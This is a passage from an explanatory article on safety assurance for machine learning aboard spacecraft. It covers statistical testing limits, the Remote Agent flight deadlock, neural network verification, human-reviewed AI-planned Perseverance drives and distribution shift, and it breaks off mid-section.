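# Safety Assurance for Machine Learning in Space and Other Places Where It Cannot Easily Be Corrected

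## What does machine learning do in space, and why is it hard to correct there?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For most software on Earth, part of that work happens after release, when engineers watch the program run, find faults and ship new versions. This is harder with spacecraft. A small satellite in low orbit may be in radio contact for only ten minutes at a time, a command to the outer planets can take hours to arrive, and people rarely go up to replace a broken part. Vehicles under ice or in the deep sea and devices inside the body are also hard to correct, to varying degrees.

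Engineers now use machine learning to give some spacecraft programs that are trained on data instead of written by hand. A trained model that runs on the spacecraft's own computer, rather than on Earth, is an *onboard model*. Onboard models sort pictures and pick targets, and since October 2025 they have also turned satellites. Their faults are harder to foresee than those of ordinary code, which is a problem because faults in space are also hard to fix.

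### Training, weights and inference

A model is a function that maps inputs to outputs, and *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside it. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, describe a cloud detector with about 2.5 million such numbers. Its early layers boil a picture $x$ down to a list of features $f(x)$. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the picture is cloudy:

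$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f(x) + b)}}$$

Above 0.5, the picture counts as cloudy. Nowhere does the program contain a written rule about clouds.

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers (labels), and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the model's outputs come close to the labels. SpIRIT's team used 76,800 labelled image tiles from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission. Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The model acts in a simulation, and a formula called the reward scores the outcome. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports training a controller for the small German satellite InnoCube this way. The last round of training alone took a billion simulated time steps.

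*Inference* means running the finished model on a new input, and it takes very little computation. InnoCube's controller, running on a 40 MHz microcontroller, takes about 38 milliseconds to turn the latest sensor readings into three commands for the reaction wheels, the motor-driven flywheels that rotate the satellite. Developers usually train the model on Earth, freeze its weights and send only the trained model to the spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frozen control network typically gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Randomness in flight is therefore a small worry compared with an input that nobody thought to test.

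Older artificial intelligence followed if-then rules that people wrote and others could read, review and test. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European body that writes common standards for space projects, says existing software standards suit such rules well. For more complex learned models, however, it says inspecting the code is pointless, because the code mostly performs multiplication and the learned weights determine the model's behaviour.

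*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. A cloud detector can pass verification with a high score on archived test pictures but fail validation because the new camera's pictures look different. Both checks are harder for learned models. As ECSS notes, developers often use machine learning where requirements are hard to write down. It is hard, for example, to define how a cloud looks over a salt lake. According to Hobbs and colleagues, spacecraft testers have traditionally checked that code runs properly on the flight computer, often by feeding it recorded data. Recorded data does not change in response to the controller's actions, so the test cannot show what the controller would do after a wrong turn. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a "trust gap" in which autonomous systems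 have not been tested enough to earn trust, and without that trust they do not get more test time.

### The jobs

Cloud screening is the simplest use of machine learning in space. An imaging satellite takes more pictures than its radio link to Earth (the downlink) can carry, and clouds spoil many of them. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) presents a neural network built for Phi-Sat-1, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite. The network marks a picture as cloudy when clouds cover at least 70 percent of it, and the satellite sends only the other pictures to Earth.

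In target selection, the software picks what to photograph or measure. *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a July 2025 flight test on a commercial satellite. The satellite photographed the ground ahead, an onboard model analysed the picture, and the software worked out where to point the instrument, all in under 90 seconds with no human involved.

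The same methods can also detect faults in the spacecraft itself. ECSS lists health monitoring among the possible uses. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), which surveys past missions, reports that ESA's OPS-SAT, a flying laboratory for onboard computing launched in December 2019, trained a model in orbit for fault detection and recovery.

Relative navigation means working out a spacecraft's position and orientation relative to something else, such as a docking port or a landing site. Lupu and colleagues flew a network that does a small part of this. It outlines the Moon in thermal images so that the satellite can turn to center the Moon in the frame. They had already tried the same network on the ground with close-up images of spacecraft parts, and their satellite is the forerunner of a formation-flying and rendezvous mission.

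Of the uses of machine learning in space, control is where a wrong output leads most directly to a wrong movement. On 30 October 2025, InnoCube's learned controller turned the satellite to a commanded orientation and settled to within one degree on every axis after 114 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues flew a network that worked one level higher, choosing pointing directions while conventional software controlled the wheels. It had to aim a sensor at a target while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun drew near the target, the network correctly gave up the target and turned the sensor away.

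### From planners to trained networks

Spacecraft operated autonomously before they used machine learning. In 1998 NASA launched Deep Space 1 with Remote Agent, a program that controlled the craft by symbolic reasoning and planning. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment later combined planning with machine learning. It operated the satellite Earth Observing-1 from 2004 to 2017, taking over 67,000 images and issuing about 3 million commands, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. A hand-programmed planner scheduled everything except orbit changes. A support vector machine, which learns boundaries between classes from labelled examples, classified what was in the images as snow, water, ice, land or cloud, and hand-written software acted on those labels.

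AEGIS, the program that picks rocks for Mars rovers to examine, finds sharp edges in a picture, joins them into closed outlines and ranks the outlined objects by properties that scientists have chosen (Francis and Estlin, *Automating Science on Mars*, 2018). It contains no trained network. JPL sent it to the rover Opportunity in 2009 and to Curiosity in October 2015. On Curiosity, the team gradually let it do more over several months, until it could aim and fire the rover's rock-vaporising laser, and released it for routine use in May 2016. Built-in checks keep it from aiming the laser at the rover or the telescope at the Sun. The French satellite DEMETER carried a small neural network in 2004, but the next one in the list that Lupu and colleagues compiled from public information was on OPS-SAT, fifteen years later. Phi-Sat-1, launched on 3 September 2020 (ESA, *Phi sats programme*), carried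 a deep network on a dedicated chip. No pictures from its new sensor existed before launch, so the team trained the network on pictures adapted from earlier missions. The satellite therefore saved every picture at first, along with the network's result, so that people could check it (eeNews Europe, *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip*). Its successor, Phi-Sat-2, launched on 16 August 2024 (ESA, *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation*, 2024).

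Several flights then followed in quick succession. On 8 August 2025, Lupu's group trained a network on a satellite's own graphics processor, which was, according to the public record, a first for a free-flying spacecraft. Labels for 40 pictures of the Moon went up by radio, and the training took about 13 minutes. Later that year, the company Starcloud trained a small language model in orbit. Du, Del Prete and colleagues ran a foundation model, a large general model that can serve many tasks, on the International Space Station after shrinking it from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes (*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, 2025). InnoCube's controller flew in October 2025, and the Moon tracker worked properly for the first time in January 2026.

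### Four abilities behind "recoverable"

To correct a fault, operators need to observe it, diagnose it, and then change the software or, if software is not the cause, repair or retrieve the hardware. A mission can have only some of these abilities, and the word "unrecoverable" does not specify which ones it lacks.

Operators observe a spacecraft mainly through telemetry, the compact status data it sends home. SpIRIT could send about one megabyte a day, a fraction of a single full-resolution picture. Some faults leave no trace in telemetry for months. On the satellite of Lupu and colleagues, the file system normally checks a file for corruption only when a program reads it, so damage to an unused file can go unnoticed. The team ran full checks six and twelve months after launch and found no corruption, but between the checks nobody could have been sure that the unused files were intact.

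Their Moon tracker is a good example of diagnosis. The first attempt, on 25 November 2025, ended when the code crashed, and in the second a filter that estimates the Moon's position went wrong. In early January the satellite kept swinging past the Moon and back. The engineers found that the camera software was queueing four frames, at one frame a second, so the controller was working from outdated images. Someone had also inadvertently set the control gain to 2, so an error of 10 pixels produced a correction of 20. The engineers cut the queue to one frame, doubled the frame rate and lowered the gain in two steps to one half. The average pointing error over the first three minutes fell from about 200 pixels on 6 January to 7 on 26 January. The trained network caused only the small wobble that remained. The work took two months on a satellite in low orbit, with the engineers free to fail and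 try again.

Operators can change the software on more missions than outsiders might expect. InnoCube's operators can upload a new network as one small file and switch between stored networks by command. The Mars rovers received AEGIS years after landing.

Hardware is the main barrier to testing and correcting models in orbit. Soon after SpIRIT's team updated its cloud model in orbit, anomalies ended reliable access to the onboard computer. The team had recovered results for 20 pictures and could not test the rest. Du and colleagues ran into two hardware faults. A broken imager on the space station kept them from using live pictures, so they sent up stored ones, and a faulty payload interface on the satellite Kanyini ruled out a flight test there.

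| Case | Observe the fault | Diagnose it | Change the software | Repair or retrieve the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanosatellite in low orbit | In short passes, mostly by telemetry | Over days or weeks, by repeating the test | Yes, while radio and computer work | No |
| Mars rover | With pictures, often by the next day | Yes, with the help of a twin rover on Earth | Yes, after tests on the twin | No |
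| Mars lander in its last minutes of descent | Only after the event | Only after the event, if the data survive | No | No |
| Distant probe | Hours late, at low data rates | Slowly, since each question costs a round trip | Yes, slowly, while the probe can receive commands | No |

Operators patch many spacecraft in flight, but how easily a craft can be corrected may change during its mission. A team can test and replace a lander's software during the months of cruise to Mars. It cannot correct the lander during the last stretch of the descent, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel each way between Mars and Earth, and the landing is over before any answer could arrive. Many missions are impossible to correct only during a few minutes like these, but those minutes determine whether the mission succeeds.

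For the rest of the time, a spacecraft can wait for instructions in *safe mode*, a minimal state in which it keeps power and contact, typically with its solar panels turned to the Sun. InnoCube has a simpler version. If the satellite exceeds a set limit, such as 20 degrees of rotation per second, separate software shuts off the learned controller, stops commanding the wheels and later powers them down. The satellite may then tumble, which does no harm because it has solar panels on every long side. It stays in this state until the operators reset it. A lander a kilometre above the ground cannot wait for instructions in this way, because it would crash.

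A wrong cloud mask (the model's marking of what is cloud) and a wrong landing decision need different assurance. For Phi-Sat-1, Giuffrida and colleagues needed a network with at least 85 percent accuracy and at most 1.2 percent false positives, which are clear pictures marked as cloudy. The limit on false positives is stricter because that mistake does more harm. A cloudy picture marked as clear wastes some downlink, but when the satellite discards a good picture, both the picture and the evidence of the mistake are lost. Still, the satellite will take many more pictures, and the mission can tolerate a known rate of loss. The network reached 92 percent accuracy and 1 percent false positives on test pictures, which was a sound case for flying it for this job.

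A landing happens only once, so a low average error rate gives little assurance. Safety engineers in aviation work with targets such as less than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, a figure ECSS cites to show how far apart safety engineering and machine learning are. CloudScout's final test set held 11,226 pictures, which is enough to check a 1.2 percent error limit but far too few to show that an error occurs less than once in a million. The developers of a landing system also need to know what happens in the worst case, how the system behaves in conditions the training data lacked, and whether something simpler can take over in time. How much evidence they need depends more on the use than on the model, which is why space agencies grade software by the worst effect of its failure. A network much like the one that discards cloudy pictures would need much stronger evidence if a lander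 relied on it to tell smooth ground from boulders.

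## How much can be shown before launch?

Before launch, a team can run a model on many test cases and count the errors, or try to prove mathematically that certain errors never occur. Testing works for any model, but it takes too long to be practical when the mission can tolerate only very rare failures. A proof covers every case, but somebody first has to write down exactly what the model must do, and nobody knows how to do that for images. If the model stays on Earth, it is easier to have people check each output before sending it to the spacecraft.

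### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a model fails any one trial with an unknown probability $p$. A trial could be one picture or one simulated landing. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the odds of another, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A model with a high $p$ would rarely manage a long clean run. Testers who have seen such a run can therefore rule out every value of $p$ that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left satisfies

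$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. They need about 3,000 such trials to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. If they want to allow for a single failure, they need about 4,700 trials for the one-in-1,000 claim.

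For software that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. Showing that software meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophe in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years.

The target is reasonable for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure over 30 years. A space mission is easier to test for in this respect, because a lander lands only once. If its team could accept a one-in-1,000 chance that the vision system ruins the landing, 3,000 simulated landings without a failure would be enough, provided that they were like the real one.

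### Why testing does not reach one in a billion

Software does not wear out. It fails when an input runs into a design flaw, and because inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures look random. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this picture to work out how long testing would take. If a program handles $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, its chance of failing within $t$ hours is

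$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second. To keep the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, it must fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the expected wait to about 114 years, but a single failure would still be weak evidence of the true failure rate.

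Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing six bugs cut one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target once 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take more than 300,000 years. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Early in testing, the time already spent testing was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times.

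The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the probability could be as high as one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. When several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Networks trained on the same pictures are obviously at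 risk of this.

A team also cannot test whether versions fail independently at this level. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A team could test for a hundred years, most likely see no shared failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini came at the question through Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence changes. For somebody who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

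$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. Much greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the development method's track record, which is usually short. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of $11/12$ that the next one will be good.

They also warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so a repaired program has to build up its failure-free hours again. Retraining a network is a drastic fix because it can change every weight at once.

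These arguments have limits. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program takes one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough even for their extreme target. They set the case aside because real-time systems are rarely like this, but an onboard model that chooses one rock a day is much closer to it than a flight controller is. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their message but denied ever having set a hard numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the doubt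 was now about the simulator and the *oracle*, the part of the test that decides whether an answer is right.

Their 1993 paper also suggests designing the system so that it never needs ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to get any further safety from separate equipment. A spacecraft team can do the same with a learned model by letting simpler software overrule it. The team then needs perhaps 30,000 trials of the model without a failure, which it can run in simulation.

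### When the trials are not like the mission

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the conditions from which the trials came. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must statistically resemble the inputs in use, and that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. Three thousand simulated landings at noon are no evidence of how the system will perform in long evening shadows. Simulated images may also differ from those the camera will take.

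It is also easy to count trials as independent when they are not. Frames from the same simulated descent share terrain, lighting and trajectory, so 3,000 frames from three descents provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Repeating the same trial with a frozen network adds no evidence.

NASA faced both problems, too few trials and trials unlike the flight, with Remote Agent, which took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. Ground teams normally write out every command and check the sequence against the spacecraft's known limits. Remote Agent received goals and wrote its own sequences, so nobody could check them all beforehand. Remote Agent was not a trained network, but this worried engineers for the same reason that learned models do.

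### Remote Agent

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes Remote Agent and its testing. A planner turned goals into a plan. An "executive" carried out the plan by running several tasks at once, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone identified what had failed and suggested repairs. If anything went badly wrong, ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent off with a single command.

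The most realistic test machines were scarce and ran no faster than real time. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. It therefore ran most tests on cheap machines with simple simulators, which could run up to seven times faster than real time. These tests covered about 200 variations of the planner's starting state and goals, hundreds of likely equipment failures, and twenty scenarios for the whole system. The team also ran six failure scenarios on a more realistic machine and found no bugs. On the machines most like the spacecraft, it tested the expected course of the experiment and ran some checks on health, safety and timing.

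Nayak and colleagues report that this turned up more than 800 bugs in six months, while *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, gives a figure of 100 to 200 in 18 months. As the flight came closer, the team grew reluctant to fix bugs, because each fix meant testing the system again. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often seemed safer to fly with a known bug and choose a scenario that would avoid it.

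The planner's tests had different gaps. The team had chosen them so that every pair of parameter values appeared in some test, but had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take more than an hour. Some failures also depended on an exact relation among three quantities, which tests of pairs could not reliably produce. Near the end, the engineers used their knowledge of the planner to find 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests around them. They found two more bugs and learned that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5 percent of possible start times. Engineers cannot get a comparable list of cases to test from a trained network.

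The flight began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. An earlier, unrelated fault on the spacecraft had used up time, so the team skipped a 12-hour warm-up and went straight to a two-day scenario. Almost at once, the planner began searching in an order that nobody had seen on the ground, because the file of target asteroids aboard differed from the one used in the tests. The planner still produced a correct plan.

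At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop. The executive had deadlocked. One of its tasks repeatedly checked a counter to see whether a certain event had happened and, if it had not, went to sleep until the event came. In flight, the event came between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. The task that had produced the event was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task, so neither could continue. The programmers should have put the check and the sleep in a critical section, which makes them a single step that nothing can interrupt.

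By then Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives. The team found the cause on Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it, because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. They accepted a new six-hour scenario, which the team had designed and tested in about ten hours, and it ran on Friday. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up, but it went on to meet the remaining objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes the last simulated failure, a thruster stuck off, which Remote Agent detected and handled by switching to other thrusters.

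According to Havelund and colleagues, the deadlock had never appeared in over 300 hours of system tests. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 clean hours show only that a failure comes less than about once in 100 hours. A program that failed that often would have nearly one chance in five of failing in its first 20 hours, which is how long Remote Agent ran. The two tasks had also raced thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, which would be much stronger evidence than the test hours if the timing in flight had been the same. But the order in which tasks run depends heavily on what else the computer is doing, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions aboard.

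Another NASA group had found this kind of error two years earlier, in 1997, when Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker takes a simplified description of a program and works through every state the description can reach, including every order in which the tasks might interrupt one another, rather than running the program on selected cases. The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line description. Each SPIN run then took between half a second and 20 seconds and explored up to 200,000 states.

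In 1997, the group checked part of Remote Agent's executive against two written properties. Every task had to release its locks (its claims on parts of the spacecraft) before it ended, and a task had to stop if a condition it relied on no longer held. The check exposed five errors, four of them serious. One was a missing critical section between a check and a sleep, the same pattern that later stopped Remote Agent in flight. The developers fixed the errors the group found, but the faulty code that flew was in a different part of the executive and was written after the analysis ended.

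On the Friday of the flight, the group took the source code and tried to find the bug over the weekend without the flight team's help. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know what looked suspicious, built a small model of those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock, which 300 hours of testing had missed. The test was not quite blind, because the group had heard that the fault involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. Before the flight, the group had never had the staff or the task to check the whole program.

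### Proving things about a neural network

Model checking suited the executive because a simplified version of it had a manageable number of states and engineers could write each requirement in a sentence. A neural network takes continuous numbers as input, so nobody can list its states. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, can instead pass a range of inputs through the network at once and calculate bounds on the output.

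The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Take a tiny network with two inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(2a-b) - \mathrm{relu}(a+b)$$

The function relu, which many networks use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let $a$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and suppose that the requirement is that $y$ stays below 0.5. The verifier first finds the range of each part:

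- $2a-b$ lies between $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and $1.2-0.1=1.1$.
- $a+b$ lies between $0.4+0.1=0.5$ and $0.6+0.3=0.9$.

Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second from the first puts $y$ between $0.5-0.9=-0.4$ and $1.1-0.5=0.6$. Since 0.6 is above the limit, the proof fails.

The requirement is still true. Both relus pass their inputs through, so $y$ is $a-2b$, which lies between $-0.2$ and $0.4$. Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.6 because it combined the largest value of $2a-b$, which needs $a=0.6$, with the smallest value of $a+b$, which needs $a=0.4$, even though $a$ has the same value in both. The true output never falls outside the bounds, but they may be too loose to be useful.

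A verifier can tighten the bounds by cutting the input range into pieces. With four equal slices of $a$, the upper bounds are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which proves the requirement. The verifier can also track the formulas instead of just the ranges, which gives the exact answer here. This gets harder when a relu could either pass or block its input within the range, because the verifier may have to consider both cases. Twenty such units give up to about a million combinations, and fifty give up to about a million billion. Good verifiers rule out most of these without examining them, but the computation required still limits the size of network they can handle.

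Verification finds real faults in small networks. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes Cofer's work with Liu and Osipychev on a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They used Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at exactly the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Random test flights might rarely include that exact distance.

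Conventional measures of test quality would not have helped. Flight software testers usually measure how much of the code their tests run, then examine the code that never ran for signs of missing requirements or unwanted functions. Cofer notes that 100 percent coverage is too easy to reach in a neural network. Nearly any input runs the same multiplications, whether or not the network has learned something dangerous.

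Cofer thinks engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour in networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, even in the most critical aircraft functions. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which uses networks to save memory or computing time in a job that other software could also do. Testers can even cover the input range of such simple networks so densely that little room remains for unexpected behaviour.

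A satellite controller that turns sensor readings into wheel commands has more in common with ACAS Xu than with a camera system. But each command changes the next reading, so a proof about one command does not establish what happens after thousands. The verifier would also have to include the satellite's motion, and the proof would then depend on the equations for that motion. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Even the network may differ from the one in the proof, if engineers later compress it for the flight computer.

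### Why nobody can specify a boulder

Proving that a lander's network recognises boulders would require a rule for deciding whether each possible image shows a boulder. Nobody has such a rule, because a boulder can be bright or dark, half buried, or visible only by its shadow, and a crater lit from the other side can look much the same. If engineers could write the rule down, the lander could use it instead of the network.

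A specification can require that small changes to a picture not change the network's answer. For a picture that people have labelled "boulder", a verifier might prove that the network still answers "boulder" if each pixel becomes up to 1 percent brighter or darker. That rules out some erratic behaviour. But the proof covers only pictures that close to the original, and when the Sun moves, a shadow can change thousands of pixels by far more than 1 percent. If the network gets the original picture wrong, the same kind of proof will show that it gets all the nearby ones wrong too.

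Cofer suggests describing scenes instead of pixels. Engineers could list what varies, such as the size of the boulder or the height of the Sun, use a graphics program to draw the pictures, and report which combinations they had covered. This is a more sensible way to choose tests, but results from drawn pictures may not hold for the real ones used during landing.

Cofer concluded in 2023 that complex networks, including those for vision, could not yet meet the objectives for highly critical aircraft functions. A US report that covers work up to September 2024, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still calls for significant advances before such systems can be certified. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list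 the evidence that a certifier should want: a description of all foreseeable operating conditions, data that represent them, and tests at each stage from the trained model to the version that runs aboard. They do not say how much of this is enough for a given level of danger. They also cover only fixed networks that learned from labelled examples, which excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as InnoCube's.

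### Checking the plan instead of the planner

All of this concerns models whose outputs take effect before anyone sees them. When a model runs on Earth and its plans go through operators before reaching a spacecraft, the operators need to know only whether each plan is safe, not how the model behaves on every possible input.

NASA's JPL used a model in this way for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, the first drives on another world that AI had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model, Anthropic's vision-capable Claude, created safe routes without input from human route planners. According to the same article, Claude worked from the same images and data that human planners use and produced *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's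 AI-Planned Drive on Mars* adds that Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars, and that the second drive covered 246 metres.

According to *NASA's Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, engineers ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover, compared more than 500,000 telemetry variables, and reviewed the plans themselves before sending the commands. A language model is far too large and complex for the proofs described above, and two good drives provide almost no statistical evidence of its reliability. The drives were still not reckless, because the engineers only had to judge two routes. The rover also chose its own path between waypoints, and JPL's visualisation shows why it took one path rather than another.

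Checking each plan on Earth wastes some of a rover's time, because the plan has to be ready before the day's events are known and so tends to leave room for activities that run long. Since late 2023, Perseverance has carried the On Board Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that the planner wastes less time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that it has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent. However, operators can no longer inspect each schedule before the rover acts on it, so they have to rely on what they know about the planner.

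## What happens when conditions in space differ from the training data?

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. When it happens, the weights stay the same, the program runs normally, and every input still gets an answer. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that models applied to new regions, seasons or sensors can become less accurate without giving any error signal. People on the ground may not see the mistakes either, because onboard models increasingly determine which observations reach them, as *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

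### Covariate shift, concept shift and some arithmetic

Write $X$ for the inputs, such as pictures, and $Y$ for the right answers. Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, define *covariate shift* by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{flight}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{flight}}(Y \mid X)$$

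In one kind of shift, the satellite receives a different mix of pictures than the training data contained, but the right answer for any given picture stays the same. In *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a battery temperature that would mean a fault in a new satellite may be normal in an old one.

Telemetry changes in this way as equipment wears out and the spacecraft switches between modes. In *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025) trained networks to forecast telemetry from an ESA mission in which several groups of channels drifted severely, and updated the networks every month. Networks that learned only from the latest month made three to four times the squared error of networks that learned from the whole history, so the old data were still useful as conditions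 changed.

Covariate shift can do a lot of harm without any unusual pictures. Suppose that a cloud classifier is right 98 percent of the time over land and sea but only 70 percent of the time over ice, where it has to tell white cloud from white ground. If 5 percent of the pictures show ice, its error rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.034$$

or 3.4 percent. In polar spring, or after a change of orbit, ice might make up 30 percent of the pictures:

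$$0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.104$$

The error rate has tripled to 10.4 percent, although the model has not changed and performs as well over ice as before.

The team could have predicted this before launch by giving each test picture a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{flight}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is how common pictures like $x$ are in the training data (and in test data from the same source), and $p_{\text{flight}}(x)$ is how common they will be in flight. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the classifier gets 190 of the 9,500 land and sea pictures wrong and 150 of the 500 ice pictures. With weighting, each ice picture counts as $0.30/0.05 = 6$ pictures, and each of the others as $0.70/0.95 \approx 0.74$. The weighted errors come to $150 \times 6 + 190 \times 0.74 \approx 1{,}040$, or 10.4 percent of 10,000. Developers can use the same weights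 in training, so that mistakes on ice pictures count more.

If the training data contain no ice, there are no ice pictures to count six times, and the formula divides by zero because $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero. The method is also unreliable when ice pictures are merely rare. With only five in 10,000, each would count 600 times, and a single extra mistake would move the estimated error rate by six percentage points. The team also has to know what the satellite will see. The share of ice under a planned orbit is easy to predict, but the look of a surface that nobody has photographed is very hard to predict. Under concept shift, reweighting only gives outdated labels more influence.

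### New cameras, seasons and places

Like the developers of Phi-Sat-1, Bonham-Carter's team at the Canadian company Mission Control had to train a model without any pictures taken in orbit by the satellite's camera. The model was meant to sort pictures into eleven classes of land cover for Mission Persistence, a small satellite due for launch in June 2025. The team took pictures from Sentinel-2, the European mission that also supplied SpIRIT's training data, and converted them to resemble the output of the satellite's own camera. The compilers of the main dataset had deliberately chosen pictures without clouds, so the team added 9,714 pictures of clouds and 2,953 of snow.

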